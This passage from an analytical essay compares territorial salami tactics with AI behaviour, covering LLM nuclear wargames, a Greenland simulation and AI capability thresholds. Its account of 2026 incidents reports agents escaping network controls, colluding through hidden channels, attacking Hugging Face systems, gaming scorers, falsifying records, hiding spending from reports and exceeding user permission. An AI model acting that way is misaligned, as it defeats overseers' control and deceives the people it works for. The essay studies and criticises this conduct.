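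*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two early studies of this kind. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Payne thought such studies gave players too little time to build reputations and learn about each other, so he built a longer game.

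### A ladder with thirty options

He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more warheads and a young president who fears looking weak. Beta has a much larger army and an unpredictable leader who likes dramatic gestures.

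Each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but each one had a hidden value. Ten of them give an idea of the scale:

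| Option | Hidden value |
| --- | --- |
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Large-scale military exercises | 40 |
| Border incursions and reconnaissance flights | 50 |
| Full-scale conventional assault | 80 |
| Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 |
| Nuclear threat against the opponent's forces | 350 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
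| Nuclear threat against major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers | 1000 |

The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and wins outright once it is five points ahead. If neither side gets that far ahead, the one with more territory when the turns run out wins. The two highest threats count only as much as the nuclear threat at 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon.

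Taken literally, the rule means that a state that moves nuclear weapons forward gains ground from a rival that launches a full-scale army assault. A real threat gains land only if the target gives it up, and Altman found only two cases of that since 1945. In Payne's game the program transfers the land instead, so the results can't show whether models would choose to seize territory or demand it.

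### What deadlines changed

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Claude's record is weak evidence of skill, since a player with an even chance in every game would do at least that well about one time in five. The split by type of scenario is more striking. Claude won all six of its games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, but only two of its six games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random over its 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been about 3 per cent.

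GPT-5.2's average action also rose, from 78 to 200 on the hidden scale. In one game over mining rights, whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover, and won by choosing a tactical nuclear strike. In another game, Payne describes GPT-5.2's moves as mostly restrained for 18 turns. Near the end, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs, and GPT-5.2 then chose a series of nuclear strikes. This sudden break after long restraint resembles the one in Gieczewski's model, but the approaching deadline seems to have mattered more than any rise in Gemini's demands.

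The deadline may be only part of the cause, because the scenarios that had one also tended to have more frightening instructions. One said that the side that struck first would likely survive, and another said that with national annihilation as the alternative, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. That would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

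### Accidents that nobody admitted

When a model chose an action with a value of 125 or more, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the program would raise it by one to three rungs, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only that model was told that the change was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. They caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks by raising less extreme nuclear options that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately.

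Payne's models had real accidents and were prompted to consider reporting them, but none told its opponent that a move was unintended. They also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. It isn't clear why they didn't use an excuse that makes small probes safer for states. An opponent could not have checked the claim, so admitting an accident may have seemed pointless.

### Signals and surprises

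The result closest to a surprise seizure is the comparison of Claude's actions with its signals.

| Value of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Fell short of its signal | Went beyond its signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 200 | 84 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 200 to 500 | 27 per cent | 3 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Above 500 | 40 per cent | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |

Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once the crisis turned nuclear. That may be right. On turn 40 of one game, for example, Claude signaled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened its opponent's cities.

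But the way he measures honesty probably explains part of the jump from 3 to 70 per cent. In his overall figures, an action matches its signal if the two are within 50 points, and the table presumably uses the same rule. A model could then announce exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as honest. In the middle band the options are 75 to 100 points apart, so an action even one rung above the signal counts as a mismatch. The measure therefore misses most surprises in conventional fighting, where a fait accompli would normally fall.

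Accidents may also have inflated the figures. GPT-5.2 ended one game with a series of strikes, exactly the option it had signaled. An accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war, and Payne's turn-by-turn list records only that result, so the move looks like an enormous deception. If his other figures were calculated the same way, they count some accidents as broken promises.

Even a perfect measure of broken signals would not measure faits accomplis. The moves are too extreme, since even the "middle" band in the table starts with a nuclear test and ends with a nuclear strike. According to an appendix, each side also saw the other's signal only on the next turn, so a false signal could not put a rival off its guard in time. Payne had both sides move at once to reproduce the uncertainty that leaders face in a crisis, which is reasonable for studying nuclear escalation. But a fait accompli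 depends on leaving the rival the last clear chance to avoid a fight, and with simultaneous moves neither side had to decide whether to start a fight over something it had already lost.

### Threats and concessions

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. He counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents seldom stepped down in response, choosing a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of the threats, or 27 per cent. The other 208 cases include both opponents who escalated and opponents who carried on at the same level, so the count doesn't show how often threats provoked escalation.

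Some of these threats were also meant to deter. Claude once warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. An opponent that launched nothing after such a warning but otherwise carried on as before would have complied, yet the threat would be counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not back them up, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model's behavior.

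No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7 per cent of all actions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules are a simpler explanation. A side that made a concession lost ground and got nothing in return, because the two sides could not make a binding agreement. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would lead to a cascade of further losses. In Maass's model, such a warning raises xR and makes even a small slice worth resisting.

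The models did accept losses in another sense. In its games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restrained moves while it lost ground.

### Were the gains small?

Payne doesn't report how much territory changed hands each turn, but the positions he mentions suggest that gains were often large and rarely secure. The lead changed in 17 of the 21 games. When Claude played itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and had won outright by turn 7. In a game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 but lost by a knockout after GPT-5.2 threatened its cities. Under these rules, a player can build a lead in small steps and lose all of it almost at once, whereas a state that occupies a reef normally keeps it unless somebody takes it back.

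Two episodes resemble salami tactics a little more closely. Claude, leading GPT-5.2 by 2.28 points, once wrote that it should consolidate its gains with conventional pressure and avoid the risks of nuclear signaling, although models seldom stopped to consolidate. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. One side let a long series of tiny territorial losses pass and finished 0.48 points behind, less than a tenth of the margin needed for a knockout. Nothing suggests that the other side planned these gains.

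### The Greenland game

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) used eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, to simulate the dispute over President Trump's push for American control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is an American ally. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, all six players chose at the same time from eight actions: making an offer, appealing to an institution, appealing to values, military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric, threatening to leave or weaken an alliance, and conceding.

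None of these actions takes territory. The American player can bargain or threaten but can't land troops, so the study can't show whether models would rather seize territory than threaten.

The instructions may strongly affect how the models act. Under neutral instructions, 10.7 per cent of actions were military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. That share rose to 28.6 per cent when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility, and was 10.9 per cent when they stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. These figures combine all six roles, so they count a Danish military buildup in the same way as an American threat. They are therefore better evidence that the wording changes the models' behavior than that it makes the American player more coercive.

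The data have serious problems. Adl and Williams checked their 3,615 games and found that only 2,185 look like real output from the models. Most of the others came from a stand-in program that produces mock answers. Their main results use only the games in English, but about one in eight of those is also mock. Failed calls to a model were recorded as friendly offers, which made the players look more cooperative than they were.

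Adl and Williams also report 58 games in which the United States won a concession without coercion, and credit DeepSeek V3.2 with a repeatable method for doing so. But 49 of the 58 come from the Danish and Chinese versions, where their check did not identify any game as real, so this result should not count as evidence.

One suggestive observation comes from a small, hand-picked set of games in which Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions and justified them in legal and institutional language. States do something similar when they describe a new structure on a disputed reef as a shelter for fishermen.

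### Instructions, scoring and training

Payne argues that the Cold War setting did not determine his results, because the models behaved differently in the same scenarios and kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played. The styles resemble those in a 2025 tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other. In that tournament, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them.

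This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't explain what they had in common. For example, 20 of the 21 games reached a value of 450 or more, which could be due to shared instructions. The leaders' biographies may also have shaped the models' language. When discussing Gemini's strategic use of unpredictability, Payne quotes a passage that his footnote attributes to Claude, which was playing the leader whose briefing called him unpredictable.

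The effect of training is harder to check. The models have learned from a great deal of writing about strategy, so their references to ladders and rungs may reflect imitation of that writing as much as analysis of the situation. The instructions also mentioned "escalation control". The models' written reasons don't always explain their actions either. GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but then failed to act on that description.

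Scoring probably matters as well. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) altered the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for "supply centers" and the first to hold 18 wins. In its version, players earn points each year for every center they hold beyond their number of military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Language models took fewer centers from one another under these rules than under the standard ones. The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, so its exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

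Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, nine months before he published. Adl and Williams used later models from the same three companies, among others, and most of the developers have released newer ones since. The two studies can't be combined to show a trend, because their rules and instructions differed too much.

### A test of seizing against threatening

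A direct comparison would need a game in which models can either take a small piece of territory or demand it under threat. The players would take turns. The challenger could wait, offer a trade, make a demand with a threat, or take a piece of any size. The defender could then accept the loss, protest or retaliate. If the defender refused a demand, the challenger would have to carry out the threat or drop it. Land would stay with whoever held it until somebody took it back.

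Researchers can start with the numbers from the earlier example based on Maass's model, in which the whole area is worth 20 and a scripted defender retaliates against any slice larger than 5. A language model that knows the defender's costs and odds should work out that it can take up to 5 at a time. If the researchers raise the defender's cost of retaliating from 4 to 5, the largest safe slice rises to 7. A language model that adjusts is weighing the defender's likely response, while one that takes the same amount as before may only be following a familiar story about small steps. Once the researchers understand how the language model plays against the scripted defender, they can replace the script with another language model.

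In the first version of the game, seizing and threatening should earn the same on average, so that a preference for either can't come from the scoring. Later versions could add a garrison, a vague red line, a deadline or a penalty for the total amount taken. The researchers should also describe the same game in different ways, such as two states on a border, two companies dividing a market, or an abstract board with no story. If a model takes small slices only when it is playing a state, its training on strategy texts is a likely explanation. Testing human players with the same instructions would show whether any of this behavior is peculiar to AI.

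The researchers should record every attempt, including threats that the defender refused, so that they do not judge the two methods by their successes alone. They would also need many more games than Payne played. If a model seizes territory in 60 per cent of games under one set of instructions and 50 per cent under another, it takes roughly 400 games with each set to detect the difference reliably.

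Mukobi and colleagues' game could serve as a more realistic second stage. Their software already counts captured centers, and players can make threats in private messages. Players give up points when they guard a center with troops, so they have a reason to leave some centers undefended. Researchers would have to check whether a threat came before each capture and whether the victim fought back.

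## Would AI agents have more or less reason than states to take in small steps?

AI agents already handle real files, accounts and money, unlike the models in Payne's games, which commanded invented armies. During 2026, companies disclosed a series of cases in which agents did things nobody had authorized. These cases provide much less evidence than a century of land grabs does. Much of it comes from the companies responsible, and some of the worst behavior happened in tests with reduced safeguards.

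### What agents took in 2026

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

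OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records, including their written reasoning. Two came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no permitted solution, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning how the scorer worked, and 21 in helping other agents. (An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.)

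The agents often recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One told the others that they needed permission, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Another wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Other cases were smaller. In June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports at least 53 incidents in which agents moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity elsewhere, sometimes when the task did not require it. In *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, Ofonagoro (2026) describes a research agent that spent test funds and left the spending out of its report. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without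 humans* and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* report that Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real systems during tests, and that by May METR had collected 44 incidents involving agents from several developers.

### Did the agents have a strategy?

The Hugging Face attack does not look like salami tactics. Having several hundred agents inside another company's systems is not a small step, and none of the motives that Wijk and colleagues list involves judging how much Hugging Face or OpenAI would tolerate. The agents did worry about being detected by a scorer that they believed would read their records, but OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read them.

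The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough test of whether agents favour small oversteps. Four recent models carried out 286 short tasks, such as sorting email or finding a figure in a folder. Each task could be done within the user's instructions, but the agents exceeded them in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. In 91 pairs of tasks, the overstep caused direct harm in one version and none in the other. Agents that took only what a user would let pass should have overstepped much more often in the harmless version. The rates were 20.8 per cent in the harmless versions and 17.9 per cent in the harmful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference.

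The overall rate barely changed when the models had more room to reason, which also suggests that calculation played little part in their behavior. But each run had a five-minute deadline, so the benchmark can't show what agents would do over weeks with the same user.

One part of the OpenAI story does look like a series of steps. By OpenAI's account, agents had been leaving one another unauthorized messages during training since May. On 6 July the company replaced the system they were using, which erased the messages, and two days later newly started agents had set up another channel. To a defender, this looks much like a rival returning to a reef. But the new agents were separate runs with their own tasks, and nothing suggests that they were carrying out a plan. Training may have made this behavior more likely.

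OpenAI itself behaved more like a defender facing salami tactics. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Unlike Spain in Florida, OpenAI could have stopped its models at little risk, so its tolerance probably had more to do with inattention than with caution.

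On this evidence, the AI agents of 2026 exceeded their limits while pursuing tasks and did not restrict themselves to what others would accept. A more calculating agent might behave differently, and a company or government could direct its agents to take small amounts.

### Six conditions compared

We can only judge whether small steps would be worthwhile for AI agents by applying the reasoning about states to them. The table does this for an agent acting for a company, and most of its entries are inferences.

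| Condition | AI agents compared with states | Effect on small steps | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of acting | much lower | encourages them | inference |
| Chance of reversal | high for access, low for copied data | mixed | inference, some incidents |
| Cost of retaliating | usually lower | discourages them | inference |
| Defender's foresight | fuller records, but few readers | mixed | incident reports |
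| Surprise | asking first may bring a refusal | encourages them | inference; one benchmark on asking |
| Credible threats and promises | easier in principle | discourages them, but may encourage extortion | theory, early experiments |

A state needs at least a boat and a few soldiers to occupy a reef, so gains below a certain size aren't worth the trouble, as in Maass's model. An AI agent can send one more request for a fraction of a cent, and its owner can run thousands of copies, so very small gains become worth taking.

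Suppose a company's agents collect data from a website that forbids it. Each visit costs the site 2 cents. A complaint costs $200 and has an even chance of ending the visits. Complaining about a single visit would save the site one cent on average, so it lets the visit go. But if the site adds up the agents' 100,000 visits in a month, they cost it $2,000, and a complaint would save $1,000 of that on average. Taking small steps therefore helps the agents only if the site keeps considering each visit separately.

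### Unmarked borders

Many of the things an agent can take have no visible border like an island's shore. A user's permission, for example, is often a sentence in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an agent to suggest emails she could delete. The agent does so, but also deletes some promotional messages. She has lost nothing she wanted, and complaining would sound fussy, but the agent has begun to decide what stays in her inbox. If she says nothing, it will be harder for her to object next time.

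A shared computer can lose 1 per cent of its capacity without anybody noticing, and copied data are even easier to overlook because the owner still has the original. These targets are more like the sea than the land. Maass suggests in *Salami Tactics* that accidental escalation may be more likely at sea and in space, where states assert control through patrols and few physical obstacles keep rivals out.

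A company can also call an overstep a malfunction, and often this will be true. A pilot who strays over a border has the same excuse, but outsiders will find it more believable for software because software fails so often. A fault in an agent repeats until somebody fixes it, so the defender should expect further losses whether or not the first was deliberate. The defender therefore has nearly as much reason to respond to an error as to a probe, even though an excuse of this kind normally reassures a defender by suggesting that nobody wants more.

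### Taking it back and hitting back

An administrator can withdraw an agent's access in seconds and restore deleted files from a backup, whereas Britain needed a fleet to recover the Falklands. But once an agent has published information or sent it to a third party, the owner may never recover every copy. When OpenAI disclosed the transfers, it was still working to remove the users' images from other companies' systems. If challengers prefer gains that are hard to reverse, as Maass argues, a strategic agent would copy data and leave passwords alone.

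Retaliating against an AI agent is also usually less dangerous than retaliating against a state. The owner of a website can block an account or sue with little risk to anyone's life. In the earlier example from Maass's model, halving what the defender loses by retaliating, from 4 to 2, would leave no slice that was both worth taking and safe to take. But a company that relies on an agent for its daily work will hesitate to switch it off over a minor overstep. And if the agent belongs to a foreign government, the defender has to consider how that government will react, so retaliation carries most of the danger it does between states.

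Punishing the agent itself may achieve little. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that believed they had already forfeited their own score, or had little time left, and so agreed to risky experiments that would help the others. One pressed another to keep such a promise because the other had nothing more to lose. A threat of punishment can't deter an agent in that position, though it may still deter the company that runs it. This is a strong argument for denial when agents act for themselves.

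### Complete records and slow readers

Defenders underestimate later slices partly because they can't see the challenger's reasoning. AI agents should be at a disadvantage here, because their reasoning can be recorded. Wijk and colleagues had records of about 1,300 agents that included the reasoning behind their actions, while nobody has comparable records for the Soviet officers at Marienborn.

However, there were so many records that the investigators had to use AI systems to search them, and those systems made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. At least 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI was later searching about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and expected this to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent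 activity*.

A quick alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response either. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service despite network restrictions. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The system had underrated the seriousness of some earlier cases.

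A defender often has no access to the full record. The agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the entry. Good records help a defender add up small losses only if the defender keeps those records itself or the agent's owner shares them.

### Asking first

An agent that asks for permission gives up surprise, as does a state that demands an island instead of seizing it. Someone may refuse the request or close the route the agent meant to use. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They exceeded their instructions in 14.0 per cent of those runs and in 21.6 per cent of the rest. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, or more careful agents may have asked more often.

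In the benchmark, a simulated user answered every question, so the agent lost little by asking. A real user may be asleep or tired of answering. The longer the wait, the more an agent with a deadline gains by going ahead and explaining later. This is an inference, but officers at remote colonial posts were in much the same position.

### Commitments that others can check

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) traces failures of cooperation between self-interested agents to missing information and a lack of credible promises. The same two problems keep states from negotiating transfers of land, but AI agents might overcome them more easily.

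The simplest proposal lets each agent read the other's program. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. An agent that submits any other program will be cheated and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that this allows full cooperation even if the agents meet only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such early constructions are brittle because they depend on an exact match. Later work replaces the match with a proof about how the other program will behave.

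Agents might also be able to prove facts about themselves. In the earlier example of ground worth 10, the defender offered only 4 and risked a seizure because a challenger with low costs couldn't prove that they were low. If it could, the defender would offer it slightly more than 9, and nobody would seize anything. The defender would still give up most of the ground to a low-cost challenger, but its average loss would fall from 5.2 to about 5.

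Much of this may not apply to language models. A reader can follow a ten-line program, but nobody can yet confidently predict what a large model will do by reading its billions of numerical settings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that disclosing source code suits only conventional software agents. It proposes that language-model agents make commitments based on shared values, but leaves open how to turn those into guarantees. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other. A company could also replace its model next month, and the new model need not keep the old one's promises.

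A more practical answer is an outside device that limits what an agent can do or penalizes it for breaking an agreement. For example, two companies could leave a deposit with a third, which would pay it out automatically if either side's agent took more than they had agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining test for language-model agents that can write their own contracts, and describes this use of contracts as largely unexplored.

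Believable commitments help both sides of a dispute. A defender could set its systems to cut off access automatically after any trespass, which would leave the challenger with the last clear chance to avoid a confrontation. A challenger could also bind itself to carry out a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship and can leave no way out when the stakes are high. Altman argues that coerced cessions are rare partly because threats are weak signals. An agent that could make its threats credible would have less need to seize things and more reason to demand them, so coercion could increase as faits accomplis became rarer.

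Automatic responses would also punish many accidents. If one run in five includes an unplanned overstep, a severe and irrevocable penalty for each would soon do more damage than the oversteps themselves.

### Officers without orders

The closest parallel to the 2026 incidents is the officer who seizes ground on his own initiative, as in Anderson's cases of unauthorized expansion. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get a passing score, while one of Altman and Lee's officers might be trying to get a promotion. In both cases the principal, the person or organization that the agent or officer acts for, did not order the action but has to decide what to do with the gain.

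A public reprimand doesn't prove that an agent acted without approval. President Monroe rebuked Andrew Jackson for taking the Spanish forts so firmly that Spain's negotiator, Luis de Onís, believed Jackson had acted alone. John Quincy Adams then used the captured forts in the negotiations, warning Onís that Spain might soon have no territory in Florida left to cede.

OpenAI has mostly behaved like a government that returns the land. It informed more than 100 organizations and said that it would not put the model from the September incident back into training. This is encouraging but a weak test, because the company had little use for most of what its agents took, and keeping it would have been risky. California is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times and misled the public about its safety measures (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents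 over 80 times, California alleges*). Given these risks, Anderson's account would also predict that OpenAI would give the gains back.

A harder case would be a company that might not even know its agent had quietly obtained a competitor's price list. A government can see that it has gained a province, but a manager who receives a good sales forecast may never ask which files the agent read to produce it. The agent that left its spending out of its report shows how a principal could keep a gain without deciding to.

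AI agents can also keep a gain through training, which armies cannot do. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing a task and doesn't notice that it exceeded its authority to do so, the effect is like promoting an officer who exceeded his, and later versions of the agent will be more likely to do the same. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had shaped the agents' behavior, so this remains a conjecture in the Hugging Face case.

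Owners can also let an agent keep ground by forgetting to withdraw a permission. In September a technology reviewer found that Meta's Muse agent had accepted $600 for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. He expected it to ask him first, but he had chosen a setting that always let it go ahead. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reported on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, done for a security vendor. In the survey, 65 per cent said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, though fewer than a third of those reported measurable damage. The vendor sells a remedy, so the figures may be too high. About a third of the organizations checked an agent's authority when it acted, while about a fifth relied on standing permissions, which tend to become broader than any one task requires. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S.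 banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some American banks were tightening the controls on their own agents.

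## Do thresholds and red lines for AI hold against gradual advance?

Most published AI thresholds apply to the companies that build AI, unlike a bank's limits on an agent's permissions, which apply to software the bank controls. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, or of computing power used as a proxy for it, at which a rule requires some action, such as better security or a delayed release.

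Developers, states and AI agents could all creep past thresholds and red lines. A developer can train a series of models, each only a little more capable than the last. A state can support its developers until they have a lead that its rivals can't undo. An agent can use slightly more access than it was given, as several did in 2026. Under a voluntary policy, a developer is both challenger and defender, because it draws the red line, judges whether it has crossed that line and decides what to do next.

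There is much less evidence on AI thresholds and red lines than on territorial disputes. It consists of about three years of company policies, some very new laws, and a proposal for use between states that nobody is known to have tried.

### Four weaknesses in current texts

The weaknesses Altman found in states' red lines all appear in AI rules. The European Union's main threshold is arbitrary, because a model just above it is no more dangerous than one just below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025).

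OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, but it is imprecise. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development too. Careful people could easily disagree about what is sufficient, and OpenAI's own leaders make that decision.

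Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI doing AI research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that this argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. A developer could go most of the way to full automation during the stage the argument left out.

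The current threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers that gap but is hard to verify. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it sees or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.

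Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To check whether this has happened, an outsider would need the test scores of unreleased models, an estimate of how fast they would have improved without AI, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and computers.

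### Anthropic drops a promise

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

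The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. In all other cases, pausing is optional.

This argument resembles that of a bystander who won't resist an aggressor alone, and it may be correct. But it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors, and every other developer can use the same excuse. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the new version among his reasons to doubt the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. His list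 is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't replace a commitment that outsiders could have held the company to.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, giving up a burdensome promise just as it was finding it harder to tell whether the promise applied. The rewrite covered far more than this threshold, and nothing shows that the difficulty caused it.

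A smaller change in 2024 followed the same course. Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It disclosed the lapse itself and explained that the short interval had favored frequent evaluations over thorough ones. That reason is sensible, but a defender who moves the line to allow each small violation can do so many times, with a sensible reason each time. The policy had nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year.

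### A threshold met in expectation

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold again, clarifying that constant or slowing overall progress would not meet it, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. This reasoning is coherent, but the revision made the threshold harder to reach.

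In its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to that version, calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

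The difference between 1.97 and 2 is well within the error of any such estimate, which is the problem with drawing an arbitrary line on a continuous scale. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

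METR published a broader study the same day. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the study and the policy together and thought Anthropic had crossed the line.

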